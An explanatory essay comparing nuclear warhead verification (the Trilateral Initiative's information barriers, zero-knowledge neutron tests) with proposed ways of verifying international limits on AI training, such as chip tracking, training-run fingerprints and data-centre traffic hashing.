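In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative, a project to find a way to check plutonium from dismantled weapons while its shape and exact composition remained secret. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, writes that the three parties considered confirming that each object was a real warhead or warhead component, but decided this posed too many security problems. They settled for confirming that each object contained weapons plutonium.

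Their solution was an information barrier, equipment that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only a yes or a no. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes a machine that would check three things about a sealed container.

1. Does it contain plutonium?
2. Is there less than one-tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239? This is true of weapons plutonium but not of the plutonium in most spent reactor fuel.
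3. Does the plutonium weigh more than an agreed minimum?

The machine measures gamma rays and neutrons with ordinary detectors, whose readings would reveal secrets if an inspector could see them directly. The specification therefore puts the electronics in a shielded cabinet that no radio signal can leave. The computers have no hard drives, and they lose everything in memory when the power goes off. If anyone opens the cabinet during a secret measurement, a separate device cuts the power.

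These precautions protect the owner of the plutonium, but the inspector needs to know that the machine works. A machine that shows a green light even for a box of lead would look exactly like a working one. The owner also can't be sure that the inspector's machine has no hidden recorder. Either side could take the equipment apart to check it, but could also tamper with it while doing so. One of the few remaining tests is to measure an object whose contents everybody knows. Inspectors can do this only with unclassified samples, which may be quite unlike the secret objects.

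The designers tried to reduce this problem by giving the machine an open mode, in which inspectors can read all the data from an unclassified sample. The measuring equipment cannot detect which mode it is in, so it should behave the same in both. But two American prototypes, built in 1999 and 2000, developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see the data needed to find the cause.

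Once both sides agree on the thresholds for a yes-or-no test, the owner also knows exactly which kinds of cheating will pass, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston pointed out in 2012 in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. If the minimum were 2 kilograms of plutonium and an object contained 4, the owner could remove almost half and still pass.

By November 2001 the two countries were close to settling the text of a model agreement. But George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin had recently taken office, and neither government was much interested in the project. Shea wrote later that the new administrations decided to "call it a success, and walk away", which they did in 2002. According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), the question of how each side could trust the equipment remained unresolved, and neither country negotiated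 an agreement to use it. Scientists continued the technical work and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. Shea and Rockwood think governments could still use the model agreement.

### A count that always comes to the same total

An information barrier has to protect a secret that it has already measured. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston wanted to avoid measuring the secret at all, so they borrowed an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

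Their 2012 paper illustrates the idea with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She puts the same secret number of marbles, say 517, in each of two buckets, then empties one bag into each. Bob counts 560 marbles in each bucket. He now knows that the bags matched, but not that each held 43. To check that the buckets started out equal, he has Alice prepare ten pairs, inspects nine of them and lets her use the tenth.

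For warheads, neutrons take the place of the marbles. A machine fires them through the object at a row of detectors on the other side. Some parts of the object block more neutrons than others, so the counts form a picture similar to an X-ray. That picture would reveal the design, so *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) explains how to compare two objects without recording such a picture. Before the inspection, the owner secretly preloads each detector with a count chosen so that the neutrons passing through a genuine warhead will bring it up to an agreed total.

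Suppose the agreed total is 1,000. The figures below are invented.

| Detector | Secret preload | Added by a genuine warhead | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 350 | 650 | 1,000 | 650 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 550 | 450 | 1,000 | 400 | 950 |

The inspector sees only the totals. If the warhead is genuine, every detector reads 1,000, the same as an empty detector would read with nothing blocking the neutrons. She can predict that result before the inspection, so she learns nothing about the design from it.

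Real counts vary by chance, and one that averages 1,000 typically strays by about √1,000, or 32. The fake's 950 could therefore be chance, but 1,200 is off by more than six times the usual variation. The size of the variation could also reveal the secret. If detector 1 started with exactly 700 every time, only the 300 neutrons passing through the warhead would vary, and the total would typically stray by about √300, or 17. After enough repetitions, the inspector could calculate the 300 from the 17. The owner prevents this by preloading the detectors with neutrons too, so that the preload varies in the same random way and the total typically strays by about 32 whatever the warhead's design.

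The owner could try to cheat by preparing preloads that suit the fake. To prevent this, the inspector has a reference warhead that she knows to be genuine, and the owner must bring a set of detectors for each object. She decides at random which set to use on which object. If the owner has prepared one set for the genuine warhead and one for the fake, she has a 50% chance of matching them the wrong way round, and then both objects give wrong totals. The owner's chance of going undetected halves with each round, to about 3% after five. Wrong totals also reveal something about the objects, so cheating puts the owner's own secrets at risk.

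The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. Anyone can count the bubbles, and the detectors have no electronics that either side could rig.

### From steel cubes to warheads

The 2014 paper relied on computer simulations. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tried the method on stacks of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes under an aluminium cover. They used seven detectors and an agreed total of 1,191 bubbles.

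When the hidden stack matched the reference, the totals varied around 1,191 as chance would predict. The researchers then tried four fakes. They easily detected the three made by swapping the left and right sides, adding a steel cube or removing one. Replacing a steel cube with aluminium gave a weaker signal, which chance would produce about 1.3% of the time, and they recommended a stricter or repeated test for such cases. They also calculated the odds for a cheat who presents ten objects, nine of them fake, if a single mismatched test misses a fake 10% of the time. The one genuine preload would reach the reference warhead by luck in 10% of cases, and the test would miss the mismatch in a tenth of the rest, so the cheat would go undetected 19% of the time, though more rounds would reduce that.

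The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. The lack of nuclear material matters because depleted uranium, which is useless as the explosive core of a bomb, blocks fast neutrons much as weapons-grade uranium does. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) reports a test of a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that uses gamma rays to tell such isotopes apart. *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* reports simulations of another approach, which uses slower neutrons and might need less than a second per measurement. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes a version in which the owner puts a filter of secret composition in the beam. The inspector sees only the combined effect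 of the filter and each object, and checks that it is the same for both objects.

*A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* also addresses the problem of rigged equipment. The inspector makes the bubble detectors herself, and the droplets in each one scatter laser light in a pattern that nobody can copy. She records the patterns at home so that she can later tell whether the warhead's owner has swapped her detectors. The owner can cut open a random sample of them to look for hidden devices.

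None of these experiments used a real warhead, and the inspector still has to get a genuine one for reference. The usual proposal is to visit a missile base unannounced and take a warhead from a deployed missile, since a country that put fakes on its own missiles would be disarming itself. Both sides would then guard the warhead until the test. No treaty now gives the United States or Russia the right to visit the other's missile bases. When the 2014 paper came out, the former White House official Steve Fetter called the method elegant but said that "the main question is whether it can be implemented in practice", according to *Physicists developing novel technique that could facilitate nuclear disarmament* (2014). Nine years later, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* found that nobody had fully worked out the best way to do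 it.

### What inspectors could check in a data centre

Researchers have proposed similar checks for AI. In 2025, when an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he worried that China might not pause too. Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody would train a model above a certain size until it had passed safety tests. Each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would want to hand over its models' weights, training data or code.

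Hardware is the simplest thing to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that inspectors could follow new AI chips from the factory because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC produces almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. A chip register, which would need political agreement more than new technology, would show where each chip went without revealing anything about the models that run on it.

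Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to find out what the chips are doing, which their location alone doesn't show.

1. From time to time, each chip stores a hash, or short fingerprint, of the weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a full record of every large training run, including the data, the code and the weights at regular intervals. It commits to the record by handing over hashes of it.
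3. Inspectors pick chips at random and read the stored fingerprints. The developer has to show which declared run each one came from.
4. Inspectors pick stretches of that run at random and repeat them. They start from one saved set of weights and check that the training leads to the next.

Inspectors can save computing power by repeating only a random sample of the run. If a developer divides a run into 10,000 stretches and falsifies 100 of them, inspectors who repeat 300 stretches have about a 95% chance of including at least one false one, and they use 3% of the computing power of the whole run. The weights and data can stay secret if the inspectors repeat the stretches on computers that both sides trust and learn only whether the results match.

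That arrangement is an information barrier, so it has the same problem as the plutonium machine. There are technical problems too. Chips can round numbers slightly differently when they repeat a calculation, so inspectors would have to accept small discrepancies, and a developer might hide something within them. Shavit also left open how to rule out a forged record that passes the test. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists this kind of proof as needing research. No prototype exists for a stricter idea, in which a large training run could start only after every party had approved it cryptographically.

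### Six layers, most of them unbuilt

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six checks, because no single one is likely to be good enough. The checks are meant for rules on very large projects, which use thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | What it checks | What stays hidden | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What work each chip did | Weights, data and code, if the analysis is confidential | Some features are common, but they are not secure enough against a government |
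| Devices that copy traffic between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The same | Engineers still have to build suitable devices and software |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing done | The same | Depends on unsolved problems in analysing the results |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whether staff know of a violation | Whatever the rules forbid staff to pass on | Governments could start soon |
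| Interviews with staff | Whether their accounts agree | Whatever the interviewers may not ask | Governments could start soon |
| Spying | Any of the above | Whatever the spies fail to find | Already in use for other purposes |

If each of the six layers missed half of all violations, and their failures were unrelated, together they would miss fewer than 2%. But their failures would probably be related, because a government determined to cheat could weaken several layers at once by choosing loyal staff, watching them closely and tampering with the chips. Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to get round the technical layers until much more research is done. Whistleblowers need no new technology, but they are least dependable in countries that punish them severely.

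One newer design tries to avoid the trust problem the way bubble detectors do. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. Each device hashes all data going in or out and sends the inspector only the hashes. The inspector can later challenge the developer to produce the data behind any hash, for checking in a secure facility.

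The developer needs to know that the device sends nothing but hashes. A passive splitter in the cable, which works like a half-silvered mirror, gives the developer a copy of the light signal going to the inspector. The splitter has no processor that anybody could have rigged. The inspector needs to know that the developer is not smuggling out results, for example in the timing of messages or in unused parts of the messages' address labels. The device therefore evens out the timing and replaces those parts with random numbers, which both sides help to generate so that neither controls them.

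If 0.1% of the records were false, inspectors would need only 3,200 random challenges to have a 96% chance of catching at least one, however much traffic the data centre handled. So far this is a design on paper, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The system would also depend on guards or cameras to make sure nobody ran an extra cable out of the building. It could stop a developer from getting the results of forbidden work out unnoticed, but not from doing the work inside.

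### Chips as the nearest thing to plutonium

All these methods assume that inspectors know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they pay more attention to watching known data centres than to finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first. Epoch AI has used satellite pictures, permits and company documents to locate about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a government could do better. It could name the owners of 15.7 million chips, but could attribute the other 4.5 million only to China as a whole or to a mixed group of smaller and unknown owners.

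Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A data centre small enough to be missed could still hold 9,000 H100s, which at 40% of their top speed would perform 10²⁵ operations in about a month. The EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more operations than that poses a systemic risk.

Chips are still the best candidate for the role that fissile material plays in nuclear treaties. Both are scarce, expensive and hard to make in secret, and a bomb design or a training method is of little use without them. But the number of chips needed to reach a given AI capability keeps falling as methods improve, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and has changed little. A chip limit that covers every dangerous project this year may therefore miss some next year.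 Lowering the limit would mean searching for smaller sites, which are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings.

Small hidden sites would be especially useful for research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a country could develop a forbidden training method on a secret cluster, then use it for a large run in a monitored data centre. To prevent this, inspectors would have to check the code of monitored runs for unfamiliar methods. Under the proposal, software would do the checking so that no one had to read the code. That would help, but a training method can be a company's most valuable secret, and the software would have to detect methods its makers had never seen.

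The comparison with warheads works less well for model weights. A country that dismantles a warhead under supervision has one fewer, but a developer that deletes a forbidden model in front of inspectors may have copied it to a few hard drives the day before, and nobody can detect the copy. Inspectors therefore have to catch a forbidden training run before it ends. By contrast, a warhead inspection that finds a fake after six months is still useful, because the owner can still surrender the real warhead.

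The zero-knowledge method also proves less than most AI rules require. It shows that one object is the same as another that everybody accepts as genuine. Similarly, repeating part of a training run checks whether the developer's record matches what the chips did. An accurate record can still describe a forbidden run, so a person or a trusted machine also has to examine the data and the finished model to judge whether the rules allow them. To do this, an AI inspection would need something like the Trilateral Initiative's green and red lights, with thresholds that a developer could aim to stay just below.

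### When civilian and military uses look alike

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 military technologies and found that two features affect how easily countries can limit them. One is how hard it is to tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely armies and businesses use the technology, which determines how many other secrets inspectors might see. Countries have managed to limit long-range missiles, which are easy to recognise and have few other uses. Drones and cyber weapons are hard to tell from their civilian versions and useful almost everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", because agreements there have almost always failed.

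Nuclear technology has only the first problem. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need to look closely, but they learn little about the rest of the country's military or economy. AI appears to have both problems. The same model can help a hospital, a bank and an air force, and one data centre may serve all three. Cankaya and colleagues also regard computing power as far more dual-use than fissile material. A treaty that banned only military uses of AI would therefore fall in the dead zone.

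A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to enforce, since inspectors would not have to know what a model was for, but it would restrict civilian models as much as military ones. Methods that hide the contents of a data centre are meant to stop inspections from exposing other secrets. If they worked, inspectors could check more thoroughly without learning more than they needed to, which would ease the conflict Coe and Vaynman describe between catching cheats and protecting those secrets. So the dead zone may exist partly because of the inspection tools countries had. But nobody has yet shown this in practice for drones or cyber weapons, and the tools for AI are mostly designs.

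The United States and China do not appear to have agreed on any such checks in 2026. Better equipment might not have changed that, since the Trilateral Initiative had working prototypes and a nearly finished legal text when two new governments lost interest. Governments can still miss an opportunity if the equipment isn't ready, and Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes so that governments have tested tools when they want them. Two rival countries could start with a small data centre training a model whose weights, data and code are already public. Each side's engineers could then try to cheat the checks or steal information, and a successful theft would reveal no secrets.
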